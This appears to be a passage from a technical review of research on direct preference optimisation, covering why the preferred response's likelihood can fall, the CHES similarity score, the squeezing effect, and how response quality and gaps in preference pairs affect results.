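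Earlier explanations for the fall in the preferred response's probability included limited model capacity, interference between many training pairs and the preceding SFT stage. None of these is necessary, since Llama-3-8B showed the fall when trained on one prompt and, even without SFT, training it to prefer "Yes" over "No" lowered the probability of "Yes" from 0.94 to 0.10. The size of the fall did depend on the loss. With IPO, which uses a squared error to steer the margin towards a fixed target, the same preference lowered "Yes" only from 0.99 to 0.95 in the model that had gone through SFT.

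The table gives the largest fall in the likelihood of y⁺ between any two steps, which overstates the lasting effect because y⁺ had often become more likely first. In four of the six settings, y⁺ was more likely after 100 steps than before training, so those runs do not count as displacement under the formal definition, which compares the start of training with the end. The exceptions were "No over Never" in OLMo-1B and "Yes over No" in Llama-3-8B.

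The harmful shift in OLMo-1B was also brief. After 5 steps of training the model to prefer "No" over "Never", the probability of "Yes" had risen by 0.40 on average. By step 25, "Yes" was no longer among the three tokens whose probability had risen most in any run, and the probability of "no" with a leading space had risen by 0.90.

The geometry of the output vectors fits these results only partly. In all six settings, the component of w⁺ − w⁻ perpendicular to w⁺ was longer than the component parallel to it, as the explanation for harmful shifts requires. The imbalance was greatest for "No over Never" in Gemma-2B, where the lengths were 3.14 and 0.16, but the likelihood of y⁺ fell least in that setting.

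### From single tokens to whole responses

Longer responses involve a hidden state at every position, which Razin and colleagues call a hidden embedding. To make the mathematics manageable, they treat each hidden embedding as a set of numbers that training can adjust independently. In a real network, the same weights produce all of them, so changing one changes others. Under the simplification, two responses that differ from the first token onward can affect each other only through the shared output vectors and the hidden embedding of the prompt, from which the model predicts both first tokens.

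Write h⁺ₖ for the hidden embedding from which the model predicts the k-th token of y⁺, and h⁻ₖ for the corresponding one in y⁻. The rate of change in the log-probability of y⁺ then contains the single-token terms for the first token, some further terms that can only raise it, and

Σₖ Σⱼ a⁺ₖⱼ ⟨h⁺ₖ, h⁺ⱼ⟩ − Σₖ Σⱼ a⁻ₖⱼ ⟨h⁺ₖ, h⁻ⱼ⟩

Each coefficient a is the inner product of the model's prediction errors at two positions, and lies between −2 and 2. The error at a position is a vector with one entry per vocabulary token. The entry for the token that actually comes next is 1 minus its predicted probability, and the entry for every other token is the negative of its predicted probability.

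The earlier example, in which a shared token follows a differing one, is a special case of this formula. The errors are (0.1, −0.1) in y⁺ and (0.4, −0.4) in y⁻. Their inner product is 0.08, while the error in y⁺ has an inner product of 0.02 with itself. If both positions have the same hidden embedding, with a length of 1, the result is 0.02 − 0.08 = −0.06, as before. The formula doesn't require the responses to match word for word. A position in y⁺ and a position in y⁻ contribute to a fall in the likelihood of y⁺ if their hidden embeddings point in similar directions and their errors do too.

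Across the three models and two preference datasets, Razin and colleagues found that on average over 69% of the coefficients were positive. They therefore set all of them to 1 and reversed the sign, so that a higher value predicts a larger fall. The result is the centred hidden embedding similarity, or CHES, score:

CHES(y⁺, y⁻) = ⟨H⁺, H⁻⟩ − ‖H⁺‖²

Here H⁺ is the sum of the hidden embeddings at all positions in y⁺, and H⁻ is the same sum for y⁻. The inner product ⟨H⁺, H⁻⟩ measures how much the two responses' embeddings overlap, which determines how much training against y⁻ also lowers the likelihood of y⁺. The squared length ‖H⁺‖² represents how much training on y⁺'s own tokens raises its likelihood. The score has the same form as the gradient condition for a fall in the likelihood of y⁺, but it uses summed embeddings instead of gradients. It takes less compute because it needs only a forward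 pass over the data.

CHES differs from similarity in the everyday sense because two identical responses score zero, which is not the maximum. Zero is the right prediction for them, since their gradients cancel and DPO changes nothing. The score is positive only when H⁻ extends further than H⁺ in the direction of H⁺.

### Testing the score on preference datasets

The coefficients that Razin and colleagues set to 1 are often far from 1, so the CHES score needed an empirical test. They used it to rank a random sample of 5,000 UltraFeedback pairs and, separately, the 9,691 pairs in AlpacaFarm, a dataset with human preferences. From each ranking they took 512 pairs at the bottom, 512 at the top and 512 around each of the 25th, 50th and 75th percentiles. They then trained a separate copy of the model on each subset and measured the average change in the log-probability of y⁺.

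On UltraFeedback, the log-probability of y⁺ fell further or rose less as the CHES percentile increased, for every model. It rose after training on subsets with low scores and fell severely after training on those with high scores. Razin and colleagues report similar findings on AlpacaFarm and with IPO.

Two alternative measures did not identify which pairs make y⁺ less likely. When Razin and colleagues ranked the pairs by length-adjusted edit distance, y⁺ became more likely in almost every subset, and the few decreases were small. The same happened when they ranked the pairs by the inner product of the two responses' final hidden embeddings.

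This does not refute the argument about shared tokens, which concerns responses that are identical apart from a few tokens. Different models answering the same prompt usually write quite different text, and edit distance is then a poor measure of how much the hidden embeddings overlap. *GAW-PO* (2026) still describes the fall as a particular risk when responses differ in only a few tokens, but its method scores each token of y⁻ by the inner product of that token's gradient with the gradients of preferred responses, rather than counting the tokens that differ.

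The test ran for only 16 updates, one pass over 512 pairs in batches of 32. It therefore shows that the CHES score predicts the early course of training, but not how well it would predict the result of a full run on a mixed dataset.

### The role of response length

Razin and colleagues noticed that y⁻ is often longer than y⁺ in high-scoring pairs and shorter in low-scoring ones. One of the highest-scoring pairs for Gemma-2B consists of two tutorials on braiding hair, with 268 tokens in y⁺ and 564 in y⁻. One of the lowest-scoring pairs for Llama-3-8B consists of a 508-token recipe for crab bisque and a 16-token non-answer.

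The pattern arises because hidden embeddings in current models nearly always have positive inner products with one another. For Llama-3-8B on UltraFeedback, more than 99% of these inner products were positive. Each extra token in y⁻ therefore tends to increase ⟨H⁺, H⁻⟩, while each extra token in y⁺ tends to increase both ⟨H⁺, H⁻⟩ and ‖H⁺‖². Suppose the average embedding of y⁺ has a squared length of 1 and an inner product of 0.8 with the average embedding of y⁻.

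| Tokens in y⁺ | Tokens in y⁻ | CHES | Length-normalised CHES |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 100 | −2,000 | −0.2 |
| 100 | 200 | +6,000 | −0.2 |
| 200 | 100 | −24,000 | −0.2 |

The length-normalised version replaces the two sums with averages. Training with DPO on a safety dataset had made models refuse fewer unsafe requests. Razin and colleagues filtered that dataset by the length-normalised score because the original score would have favoured pairs with a long y⁺.

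However, the percentile test used the original CHES score and did not compare it with a ranking by difference in length alone, so some of the success of CHES may come from length. Length can matter because a longer y⁻ often has a larger gradient and so a stronger effect on the likelihood of y⁺. But a developer could measure length without running the model, and the test does not separate the effect of length from that of similarity in content.

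*A Zeroth-Order Paradigm for LLM Preference Alignment* (2026) argues that a pair with a high score, whose responses are similar, may still hold useful local information, even if a margin-based loss is a poor way to extract it.

### What similarity within a pair leaves out

CHES looks at one pair at a time, but other pairs in the dataset can also lower y⁺. Razin and colleagues work out their effect for single-token responses. Take a pair with prompt x and preferred token y⁺, and another pair with a different prompt and the tokens v⁺ and v⁻. If the hidden embeddings of the two prompts have a positive inner product, as they did for all the prompts that the researchers checked, the other pair pushes y⁺ up or down according to the sign of

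[1 if y⁺ = v⁺] − [1 if y⁺ = v⁻] + π(v⁻|x) − π(v⁺|x)

This sum can be negative when the two pairs contradict each other, so that the token preferred in one is rejected in the other. It can also be negative when the pairs have no tokens in common. Suppose that "No" is preferred to "Never" on the first prompt and "Yes" is preferred to "Maybe" on the second, and that on the first prompt the model gives "Yes" a probability of 0.2 and "Maybe" 0.05. The sum is then 0.05 − 0.2 = −0.15. Training on the second prompt also makes "Yes" more likely on the first, which makes "No" less likely there. This may help to explain why displacement often gets worse as the number of training pairs grows.

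The preferred response may also lose probability to responses outside the dataset. *Understanding the Impact of Sampling Quality in Direct Preference Optimization* (2025) describes a test of a single gradient step on one pair. The step raised the likelihood of y⁺, lowered that of y⁻ and hardly affected unrelated responses. It also raised the likelihood of slightly reworded versions of y⁺ with the same meaning. The paper calls this "semantic spillover" and suggests it as a possible cause of displacement. The result is evidence that probability spreads to paraphrases, but not that this spread is enough to make y⁺ less likely, since y⁺ itself became more likely in the test.

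Besides similarity, a possible root cause is the training objective. *Displacement-Resistant Extensions of DPO* addresses the objective by changing the penalty for moving away from the reference model, rather than changing the data. The two approaches are compatible, because the DPO loss allows the likelihood of y⁺ to fall and the embeddings help determine which pairs cause this.

The largest gap in the theory is in predicting which responses become more likely. Razin and colleagues derive a formula for the change in the likelihood of any response z, based on how its hidden embeddings align with those of y⁺ and y⁻. The formula's coefficients can be positive or negative, and their signs follow no known pattern for an arbitrary z. CHES can rank pairs by how far the likelihood of y⁺ is likely to fall, but it does not show whether the probability will go to a paraphrase of y⁺ or to a response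 that means the opposite.

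## Where the lost probability goes

During training, much of the probability that other responses lose can move to the output that was already most likely. Ren and Sutherland (2025), in *Learning Dynamics of LLM Finetuning*, named this the squeezing effect. It comes from pushing down the probability of the rejected response, y⁻, and is strongest when y⁻ is already unlikely, as is common in off-policy data.

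### One push on an unlikely token

Suppose a model has four possible next tokens, with probabilities of 0.8, 0.15, 0.04 and 0.01, and training lowers the probability of the last one, the rejected token. For now, this example leaves out y⁺ and assumes that each logit can move independently. A gradient step then lowers the rejected token's logit by ε times one minus its probability, and raises every other logit by ε times that token's own probability. Each token's log-probability changes by its logit change minus the probability-weighted average of all four logit changes, which is about 0.65ε.

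| Token | Probability | Change in logit | Change in log-probability | Change in probability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.80 | +0.80ε | +0.15ε | +0.117ε |
| B | 0.15 | +0.15ε | −0.50ε | −0.076ε |
| C | 0.04 | +0.04ε | −0.61ε | −0.025ε |
| D (rejected) | 0.01 | −0.99ε | −1.64ε | −0.016ε |

Only response A gains probability. Response D started with little probability, so its loss accounts for just 14% of A's gain. The other 86% comes from responses B and C, which the training step did not target.

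The step raises A's logit because this is an efficient way to make D less likely. D's log-probability is its logit minus the logarithm of the sum of the exponentials of all four logits, and A contributes 80% of that sum. Lowering D's logit by a small amount δ reduces D's log-probability by 0.99δ, while raising A's logit by δ reduces it by 0.8δ.

For a small step, a token other than the rejected one gains only if its probability exceeds a threshold, which is the sum of all the squared probabilities minus the rejected token's probability. Here the threshold is 0.664 − 0.01, or about 0.65, and only A is above it. If the step pushed down A instead, the threshold would be 0.664 − 0.8, which is negative, so B, C and D would all gain. If all four tokens had a probability of 0.25, the threshold would be zero and the other three would gain equally. Squeezing therefore gets worse as the distribution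 becomes more peaked and as the rejected token becomes less likely.

Ren and Sutherland prove that, if only the output layer changes, a step of any size lowers the probability of the rejected token and raises that of the most likely other token. Whether the remaining tokens gain or lose depends on the distribution. Repeating the step makes the effect larger. In the example, three steps with ε = 1 raise A from 0.80 to 0.98 and lower B from 0.15 to 0.02.

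Luo, Deng and colleagues reproduced the effect with three classes in *Sharpness-Aware Minimization in Logit Space Efficiently Enhances Direct Preference Optimization* (2026). They trained a small model on class 0 for ten epochs to imitate SFT, then lowered the probability of class 1. Class 0 became more likely and class 2 less likely, even though no update targeted class 2. *SPS* (2026) describes the same effect in reinforcement learning, where lowering the probability of unlikely tokens makes a model's outputs less diverse.

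The "squeezing effect" and "likelihood displacement" are worth distinguishing, although Luo and colleagues treat them as two names for one phenomenon. Squeezing moves probability to the most likely output, while displacement is a fall in the likelihood of y⁺. If y⁺ is already the most likely output, squeezing raises its likelihood.

### Why the pull on y⁺ does not cancel the push

A full DPO step also pulls y⁺ up. If C is the preferred token, the pull changes the four logits by −0.80ε, −0.15ε, +0.96ε and −0.01ε. Adding the push on D gives 0, 0, +ε and −ε, so A's logit no longer rises, and its log-probability falls by 0.03ε. The same cancellation occurred in the earlier example with one logit per response, and it is why Razin and colleagues doubted that squeezing could fully explain displacement.

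The cancellation requires both tokens to follow the same text. *Learning Dynamics of Deep Learning* (Ren, 2025) gives the example of a preferred response that begins "I think" and a rejected one that begins "I don't believe". The pushes and pulls on "I" cancel completely. The squeezing also cancels at "think" and "don't", because both follow "I". After that, the contexts differ. The push on "believe" changes the model's predictions after "I don't", where y⁺ has no token to pull the other way. The pull from y⁺ affects those predictions only to the extent that its hidden states are similar. In a response of several hundred tokens, most pushes can therefore lack a matching pull.

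Pulls and pushes also accumulate differently. Each pull raises the probability of one token, and these tokens vary across a dataset. Each push on an unlikely token raises the probability of whichever token is already the most likely, so many different pushes can reinforce the same token. Ren tested this on a toy model with a vocabulary of 16 that predicts each token from the previous one. He generated preferred and rejected sequences of equal length at random, so the data favoured no token. Training on the preferred sequences alone made the predictions flatter, but adding the rejected sequences, with pushes as strong as the pulls, made them more peaked. Only the model's output layer was trainable, so the test shows that squeezing can still occur with paired updates, but not how large it is in a real language model.

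### How a step on one response affects another

The four-token example covers a single prediction. To follow the effects on other responses, Ren and Sutherland break down the change that one training step causes into three factors:

change in log-probabilities ≈ −(learning rate) × A × K × G

G is the gap between the model's prediction and the training target (the prediction error behind the CHES score, with its sign reversed), and it sets the direction and strength of the update. DPO has one gap for y⁺ and another, with the opposite sign, for y⁻. Both are multiplied by the weight that shrinks as the margin grows.

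K measures how much a parameter change that moves the logits in one context also moves them in another. It depends on both the prompt and the response so far, and it acts as a measure of how similar two contexts are to the model. In a network that recognises handwritten digits, for example, training on a 4 also raises the predicted probability of "4" for images of a 9, because the network treats the two shapes as similar.

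A converts changes in logits into changes in log-probability by subtracting their weighted average. It depends only on the model's current probabilities. In the four-token example, G gives the column of logit changes, K passes them on unchanged because there is only one context, and A subtracts 0.65ε.

A push on y⁻ therefore affects another response more strongly if the model treats the two as similar. The breakdown holds for one small step, so to apply it to a whole run, Ren and Sutherland assume that the relative influence of different examples on one another stays fairly stable during training. They checked this directly on the digit network. For language models, the full calculation required too much compute, so they tracked a lower bound on K instead.

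### Following many kinds of response through training

Ren and Sutherland then trained real language models on 5,000 random pairs from Anthropic-HH, a dataset of dialogues with human preferences, and separately on 5,000 from UltraFeedback. They used Pythia models of 410 million to 2.8 billion parameters and Qwen1.5 models of 0.5 and 1.8 billion. For 500 of the training prompts, they tracked the log-probabilities of 14 types of response, including y⁺ and y⁻, paraphrases of each, answers to other questions, unrelated sentences and shuffled words.

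During SFT, y⁺ became steadily more likely. The likelihood of paraphrases of y⁺ rose slightly and then fell, while that of shuffled words fell throughout. Preferred answers to other training questions also became more likely, even though they did not fit the prompt. Ren and Sutherland suggest this as one cause of hallucination, since the model may reuse material from an answer to another question.

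Under DPO, by contrast, the log-probability of y⁺ typically rose at first and then fell, and eventually every tracked type of response was falling. The relative speeds of the declines matched the breakdown into three factors. Paraphrases of y⁺ fell faster than y⁺ itself, which received the direct upward pull. Paraphrases of y⁻ fell more slowly than y⁻ but faster than paraphrases of y⁺. Shuffled words also fell quickly. They hardly resemble y⁻, so their fall is hard to attribute to similarity and suggests a downward push on nearly everything.

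To find where the probability had gone, Ren and Sutherland took the most likely token at each position, given the prompt and the preceding tokens of y⁺. The total log-probability of these "greedy" tokens rose from −113 to −63 over eight epochs of DPO. For comparison, SFT raised the log-probability of y⁺ from −130 to −90.

The greedy tokens do not form a response that the model would generate. As Ren points out, the model predicts each one from the preceding text of y⁺, not from the earlier greedy tokens, so the sequence may not be fluent. The rise in their probability shows that the model's next-token predictions became more peaked. This also happened when random words replaced y⁺ as the preceding text, so the effect was not limited to the training responses. Ren and Sutherland propose that this sharpening could explain why some models repeat phrases after preference training.

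The optimal model for DPO also concentrates its probability when β is small, so more peaked predictions do not prove squeezing. A more specific test is to vary how unlikely y⁻ is before DPO begins. Ren and Sutherland compared runs with zero, one and ten epochs of SFT on y⁺ before DPO. Longer SFT made the predictions more peaked and y⁻ less likely, and the likelihood of the tracked responses then fell faster during DPO. Squeezing would produce this result, but *From r to Q* also predicts, for a different reason, that the likelihood of y⁺ will fall after SFT, so the comparison does not fully separate the two explanations.

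Luo and colleagues changed the optimiser instead, using a version of sharpness-aware minimisation, which adjusts each update according to the curvature of the loss. In their theory, squeezing comes from prediction errors that grow fastest in directions of high curvature. In GPT-2 and Pythia-2.8B, the method stopped the most confident response from gaining probability and made y⁺ more likely than standard training did.

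### Training on both responses before DPO

If squeezing is worst when y⁻ is unlikely, making y⁻ more likely before DPO should reduce squeezing. Ren and Sutherland tested this by running SFT on both y⁺ and y⁻ before ordinary DPO. In many pairs y⁻ is a reasonable answer that is only slightly worse than y⁺, and DPO then lowers its likelihood again, so training on y⁻ first need not defeat the aim of preference training.

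They trained Qwen1.5-1.8B on 5,000 Anthropic-HH pairs, with two epochs of SFT and up to six of DPO. In the model trained on both responses, the greedy tokens became less likely at the start of DPO, as expected if y⁻ was now among the model's most likely outputs. Their likelihood later rose more slowly than in the standard run, and the likelihood of the other responses fell more slowly. GPT-3.5 Turbo and Claude 3 Haiku compared the two models' answers to about 1,000 test questions. The table gives the share of comparisons won by the model trained on both responses.

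| Epochs of DPO | Judged by GPT-3.5 Turbo | Judged by Claude 3 Haiku |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 47.3% | 46.8% |
| 2 | 65.2% | 51.5% |
| 4 | 69.3% | 60.5% |
| 6 | 66.7% | 54.3% |

Training on y⁻ made the model slightly worse before DPO but better afterwards. The size of the benefit is uncertain because the judges disagree, and with 1,000 comparisons, 51.5% is within sampling error of an even split. The comparisons also excluded degenerate, repetitive answers, which squeezing may cause, so they may understate any benefit. But the extra SFT data also doubled the number of example responses, which may have helped in ways unrelated to squeezing.

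Mouiche and Bahi repeated the remedy in 2026 on Pythia-410M, also with 5,000 Anthropic-HH pairs. The log-probability of y⁺ still fell.

| SFT before DPO | Change in y⁺ | Change in unrelated responses | Margin |
|---|---|---|---|
| On y⁺ only | −11.90 | −27.55 | 14.45 |
| On y⁺ and y⁻ | −12.20 | −20.27 | 8.86 |

The remedy reduced the damage to unrelated responses by about a quarter, but it did not help y⁺, and the margin was much smaller. The two experiments used different models, and their results do not directly conflict, because better answers do not require a higher log-probability for y⁺. However, the replication shows that making y⁻ more likely at the start does not reliably prevent displacement. Mouiche and Bahi instead weaken the push during training once y⁻ has become very unlikely.

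The remedy is also risky when y⁻ is harmful, because SFT would teach the model to produce y⁻ and DPO might not fully undo this. Ren suggests running SFT on a varied set of acceptable answers instead, or removing the sensitive parts of y⁻ first.

### An account in which unseen responses gain

*3D-Properties* (Yan, Miao and colleagues, 2025) describes a related sequence: the probability of y⁻ drops sharply, the push to lower y⁻ comes to outweigh the push to raise y⁺, and probability then spreads to responses that appear in no training pair. Like *Towards Analyzing and Understanding the Limitations of DPO*, the paper treats the two probabilities as the variables, which makes the slope of the loss steeper for the less likely response. As the probability of y⁻ approaches zero, the slope for y⁺ shrinks to zero, while the slope for y⁻ grows without limit if β is below 1.

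One illustrative experiment used a small network with four prompts and ten possible responses. Four responses were preferred, four were rejected, and two never appeared in a preference pair. At first, the preferred responses gained probability and the rejected ones lost it. After many more epochs, the preferred responses also lost probability, while the two unseen responses gained it.

Squeezing moves the lost probability to the output that was already most likely. In the toy model, the unseen responses gained probability even though each started at only 0.02, compared with 0.12 for each of the eight responses in the pairs. In a real language model both accounts can apply, because with off-policy data the most likely output may not appear in any pair.

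The slopes are weaker evidence than they appear that the push comes to dominate. Training changes these probabilities through logits, and converting a slope from a probability to a logit multiplies it by that probability. This cancels the division that made the slope so steep. In an appendix, Yan and colleagues acknowledge that the gradients for individual tokens of y⁺ and y⁻ are on the same scale, but argue that the imbalance can still matter over a whole sequence. They attribute the fall in the probability of y⁺ to the tokens and patterns it shares with y⁻.

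Their results on real models are also more mixed than the account implies. They trained Baichuan2-33B for one epoch on mathematics problems with responses from different sources, and measured the average log-probability per token.

| Source of y⁺ | Source of y⁻ | Change in y⁺ | Change in y⁻ |
|---|---|---|---|
| The model itself | The model itself | −0.003 | −0.004 |
| Dataset solutions | The model itself | +0.158 | −0.073 |
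| The model itself | Another model | +0.002 | −0.313 |
| Dataset solutions | Another model | +0.057 | −0.078 |

The preferred response became less likely only when the model had written both responses, and Baichuan2-13B showed the same pattern. The identity for average log-probability explains the first row, since responses sampled from the reference model must lose log-probability on average. The last row is harder to reconcile with squeezing, because y⁺ gained even though both responses were fairly unlikely at the start. Training length may explain the difference, since Ren and Sutherland ran DPO for several epochs and also saw y⁺ rise before it fell.

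### Whether one step describes a whole run

The squeezing proof covers only a single push. During DPO, the model keeps changing and the pull on y⁺ acts at the same time, so the effect of each push may not persist. Wang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding Negative Learning in Large Language Model Fine-tuning*, argue that extending the one-step account to a full run can be misleading. Tracking log-probabilities cannot show whether that account holds over a full run, because each change reflects both the pull and the push.

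A method called endpoint probing separates the two. After training, the final model answers a set of held-out prompts, and these answers serve as the endpoints. The method then computes two gradients for the DPO loss at earlier checkpoints, one from the pull on y⁺ and one from the push on y⁻. Each gradient's score is its inner product with the gradient of the SFT loss on the endpoints. The score is positive if that part of the update was moving the model towards its final answers and negative if it was moving the model away from them. The scores closely matched the actual effect of taking one step.

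The scores were positive throughout for a method that makes a model forget specific information and trains only by lowering the likelihood of certain responses. Lowering likelihoods can therefore be enough to steer a model towards a stable set of answers, as the squeezing account would suggest.

DPO behaved differently. Wang and colleagues trained Pythia-2.8B on UltraFeedback and first tested it on held-out prompts from the same dataset. The pull on y⁺ accounted for most of the model's movement towards its final answers, and the push had no clear effect in that direction. These final answers were the model's own greedy answers, so the push should have had a consistently positive score if squeezing determined what the model eventually wrote on familiar prompts.

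On prompts from a different dataset, the pull moved the model towards its final answers early in training, while the push opposed this movement. Later in training, these roles reversed. Qwen3-1.7B showed a similar change. The late effect is compatible with squeezing, since y⁻ is least likely near the end of training. Wang and colleagues suggest that this late effect may also help DPO generalise to new kinds of prompts better than SFT does.

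A component with a negative score can still help training. Removing either the push early in training or the pull late in training lowered the model's win rate. Wang and colleagues conclude that the opposing component acts as a regulariser, keeping the other from moving the model too far. They also found that gradually shifting weight from the pull to the push achieved higher win rates than standard DPO on the models they tested.

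Endpoint probing measures movement towards one final answer per prompt. Unlike the experiments with many response types, it does not show which other responses lose probability. Squeezing could therefore still sharpen a model's predictions and suppress alternatives, even where the pull on y⁺ largely determines the model's final answer.

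## How good and how different the two responses in a pair should be

The DPO loss depends on the two responses only through the margin, so a model might be able to learn from a pair even if it already writes better answers than either response. *The Delta Learning Hypothesis* (Geng, Ivison and colleagues, 2025) found that it often can, provided y⁺ is clearly better than y⁻. *What Matters in Data for DPO?* (Pan, Cai and colleagues, 2025) trained the same starting model but concluded that the quality of y⁺ matters far more than the gap in quality between y⁺ and y⁻.

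### Learning from two weak responses

Geng and colleagues hypothesise that preference training can lift a model above the quality of y⁺, even when y⁺ is no better than what the model already produces and SFT on it does harm or at best doesn't help. In their hypothesis, the model learns which direction is better from the quality gap between the two responses (the "delta").

Their simplest test defines quality as the number of bold section headings in a response. They trained Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct on responses with known numbers of headings, then counted the headings in its answers to new prompts.

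| Training | Average number of bold sections |
|---|---|
| None | 5.9 |
| SFT on 9 sections | 24.6 |
| SFT on 3 sections | 4.4 |
| SFT on 2 sections | 2.9 |
| DPO, 3 sections over 2 | 81.1 |
| DPO, 2 sections over 3 | 1.1 |
| DPO, 3 sections over 3 | 6.1 |

SFT on responses with three sections lowered the number of sections the model wrote, but DPO raised it almost fourteenfold when the same responses were preferred to ones with two sections. The results from the reversed and equal pairs rule out a general effect of preference training. The risk with such pairs is that the model learns to add headings without learning a limit, and here it turned nearly every word into a heading.

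Geng and colleagues ran a more realistic test with UltraFeedback. They removed all responses from models rated close to or above Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct, so that even the preferred responses came from weaker models. They then trained two Llama models on the remaining data and averaged their scores on eight benchmarks.

| Model | Before training | SFT on y⁺ | DPO on the pairs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct | 57.8 | 54.0 | 59.0 |
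| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | 63.9 | 56.1 | 64.5 |

In a third test, the 8B model's own answers served as y⁺ and the 3B model's answers as y⁻. DPO raised the 8B model's average from 63.9 to 64.3. SFT on its own answers lowered the average to 62.7, and DPO on reversed pairs to 63.2. The gains from DPO are small, but SFT on the same preferred responses hurt performance in all three comparisons.

### Matching a dataset from much stronger models

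Geng and colleagues then tried to replace the Tülu 3 preference data, which uses large models to write responses and GPT-4o to rate them. They kept the 271,000 prompts and the starting model, Tülu-3-8B-SFT. One small model wrote every y⁺, a smaller model from the same family wrote every y⁻, and no model rated the responses. Using a 3B model for y⁺ cut the computation for generating responses to about 6% of the original, and dropping the GPT-4o ratings saved about $10,000.

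| Training pairs | Average of 11 benchmarks | AlpacaEval 2 |
|---|---|---|
| None | 57.2 | 12.2 |
| Qwen 2.5, 1.5B over 0.5B | 59.3 | 15.8 |
| Llama 3.2, 3B over 1B | 61.1 | 24.9 |
| Qwen 2.5, 3B over 1.5B | 63.4 | 36.1 |
| Tülu 3 | 63.0 | 32.8 |

AlpacaEval 2 measures how often a judge model prefers a model's answers to those of a fixed comparison model. The best of the cheap datasets matched Tülu 3, although GPT-4o gave the dataset's preferred responses an average rating of 3.98 out of 5, compared with 4.44 for those in the Tülu 3 data. The recipe also raised OLMo-2-7B-SFT's average score from 50.0 to 55.0, compared with 54.8 for the OLMo 2 preference data.

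Qwen 2.5 3B has about the same overall average as the starting model (57.5), but it is much stronger on the MATH benchmark, where it scores 63.1 and the starting model scores 31.2. Some of the improvement in mathematics may therefore come from better examples. The Llama pairs give clearer evidence, because Llama 3.2 3B is no better than the starting model on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems (75.7 against 76.0). Training on the Llama pairs still raised the starting model's GSM8K score to 81.5.

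Labelling pairs by model size is imperfect because the smaller model sometimes writes the better answer. GPT-4o's choices matched the size labels on 80.5% of the Qwen pairs. Relabelling the pairs with GPT-4o's choices gave an average of 62.9, slightly below the 63.4 from the size labels, so this amount of disagreement did little harm.

### Where a larger gap stops helping

Geng and colleagues varied the gap by building 21 datasets, one for each pair of seven Qwen 2.5 models ranging from 0.5B to 72B parameters. GPT-4o scored 10,000 responses from each model on a five-point scale. Performance after DPO rose with the average score gap up to about 0.55 points, then levelled off. The Tülu 3 data followed the same trend. Pairs with y⁺ from the 1.5B model gave worse results than expected from their gap, probably because that model is much weaker than the model being trained.

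Similarly, better preferred responses (y⁺) helped DPO until they roughly matched the starting model's own level, but brought little further gain after that. SFT helped only if the model writing the responses was stronger than the starting model, and its gains kept growing with that model's strength. Even so, DPO with preferred responses from the 3B model gained more than SFT on responses from the 72B model.

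Two of the 21 datasets left the model worse than before preference training. In both, the 72B model wrote y⁺, while y⁻ came from the 32B model in one and the 14B model in the other. The log-likelihoods of both responses fell during training. Geng and colleagues suggest that such a fall is especially harmful when both responses are much better than the model's own, because training then suppresses good behaviour. This can't be the whole explanation, since the 32B-over-14B pairs also combined two strong responses, and training on them did not leave the model worse than before. High CHES scores might help explain the difference, but the experiment did not measure them.

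### Why two weak teachers can improve a stronger student

Geng and colleagues proved a version of their hypothesis for logistic regression, a simple classifier. Each input is a random vector in d dimensions, and its correct label depends on which side of a plane it falls on. The vector θ* perpendicular to that plane is the perfect classifier, and any other classifier is a vector whose error rate is its angle from θ* divided by 180°. A student with 80% accuracy is 36° away from θ*, and teachers with 70% and 60% accuracy are 54° and 72° away.

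For each input, y⁺ is the better teacher's label and y⁻ is the worse teacher's. The loss is the log-probability of y⁻ minus that of y⁺, without DPO's logistic function or reference model. If the teachers agree on an input, the gradients of the two terms cancel. On average over all inputs, training moves the student in the direction θ_c − θ_r, where θ_c and θ_r are the parameter vectors of the better and worse teachers, each scaled to length 1.

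Each teacher's vector has a part along θ* and an error perpendicular to it. The parts along θ* are cos 54° = 0.588 and cos 72° = 0.309. Subtracting the second from the first leaves 0.279 pointing in the correct direction, even though both teachers are worse than the student. The errors remain too, but in high dimensions random errors are almost perpendicular to the student's own error, so they rarely reinforce it. A short stretch of training improves the student if

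(α_c − α_r)(1 − α₀²) > α₀ · ⟨e₀, e_c − e_r⟩

Here α is the cosine of the angle between a classifier and θ*, and e is the classifier's error part. The subscript 0 marks the student. The left side grows with the gap between the teachers and shrinks as the student gets closer to perfect. In the example, with more than 2,000 dimensions, at least 90% of randomly chosen teacher pairs with these accuracies improve the student.

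The improvement can be tiny. If all the errors are exactly perpendicular, stopping at the best moment raises the student's accuracy from 80% to 80.2%. Replacing the 60% teacher with one that guesses at random raises the student's accuracy to 80.8%. Training for too long pulls the student towards θ_c − θ_r, which is only 57% accurate. The theorem therefore explains why a gap can help and why training should stop early, but not why the gains in language models are so large.

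### The case for better preferred responses

Pan and colleagues worked out which model minimises the DPO loss for a given dataset, without assuming that preferences follow the Bradley-Terry model. Let π⁺ and π⁻ be the distributions from which the preferred and rejected responses come, and assume that the two draws are independent. The minimiser is proportional to

π_ref(y|x) · [π⁺(y|x) / π⁻(y|x)]^(1/β)

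DPO favours responses that are more common among the preferred responses than among the rejected ones. If β = 1 and the reference model writes the rejected responses, π_ref and π⁻ cancel, and the trained model's distribution is π⁺, the distribution of preferred responses. From this case, Pan and colleagues argue that the quality of the preferred responses limits how good the trained model can become. They add that changing π⁻, the distribution of rejected responses, has little effect if the change is confined to responses that are rare under π⁺.

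They also analysed an online version in which y⁺ stays fixed and the current model keeps generating y⁻. For small β, every pair has nearly the same weight, and the gradients of the log-probabilities of a model's own samples average to zero. The push on y⁻ therefore nearly vanishes, and training is close to SFT on y⁺ with a weak penalty for moving away from the reference model. In their experiments, this version and plain SFT gave similar results. With UltraFeedback prompts, the online version scored 37.6 on AlpacaEval 2 and SFT scored 35.8, and the two differed by less than one point on the other four benchmarks.

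For the offline experiments, Pan and colleagues ranked five responses to each prompt with a reward model and trained Tülu-3-8B-SFT on different combinations of them. The results below are for 41,633 UltraFeedback prompts, and the AlpacaEval 2 win rates are adjusted for answer length.

| Preferred | Rejected | AlpacaEval 2 | GSM8K |
|---|---|---|---|
| No preference training | | 12.7 | 76.8 |
| Best | High | 33.6 | 79.0 |
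| Best | Medium | 34.2 | 80.2 |
| Best | Low | 34.5 | 80.8 |
| Best | Worst | 36.5 | 80.4 |
| High | Worst | 30.9 | 79.5 |
| Medium | Worst | 26.7 | 78.6 |
| Low | Worst | 25.8 | 79.3 |

Worsening y⁻ with y⁺ fixed at the best response added 2.9 points on AlpacaEval 2, while improving y⁺ with y⁻ fixed at the worst response added 10.7. However, the second comparison both improves y⁺ and widens the gap between the two responses.

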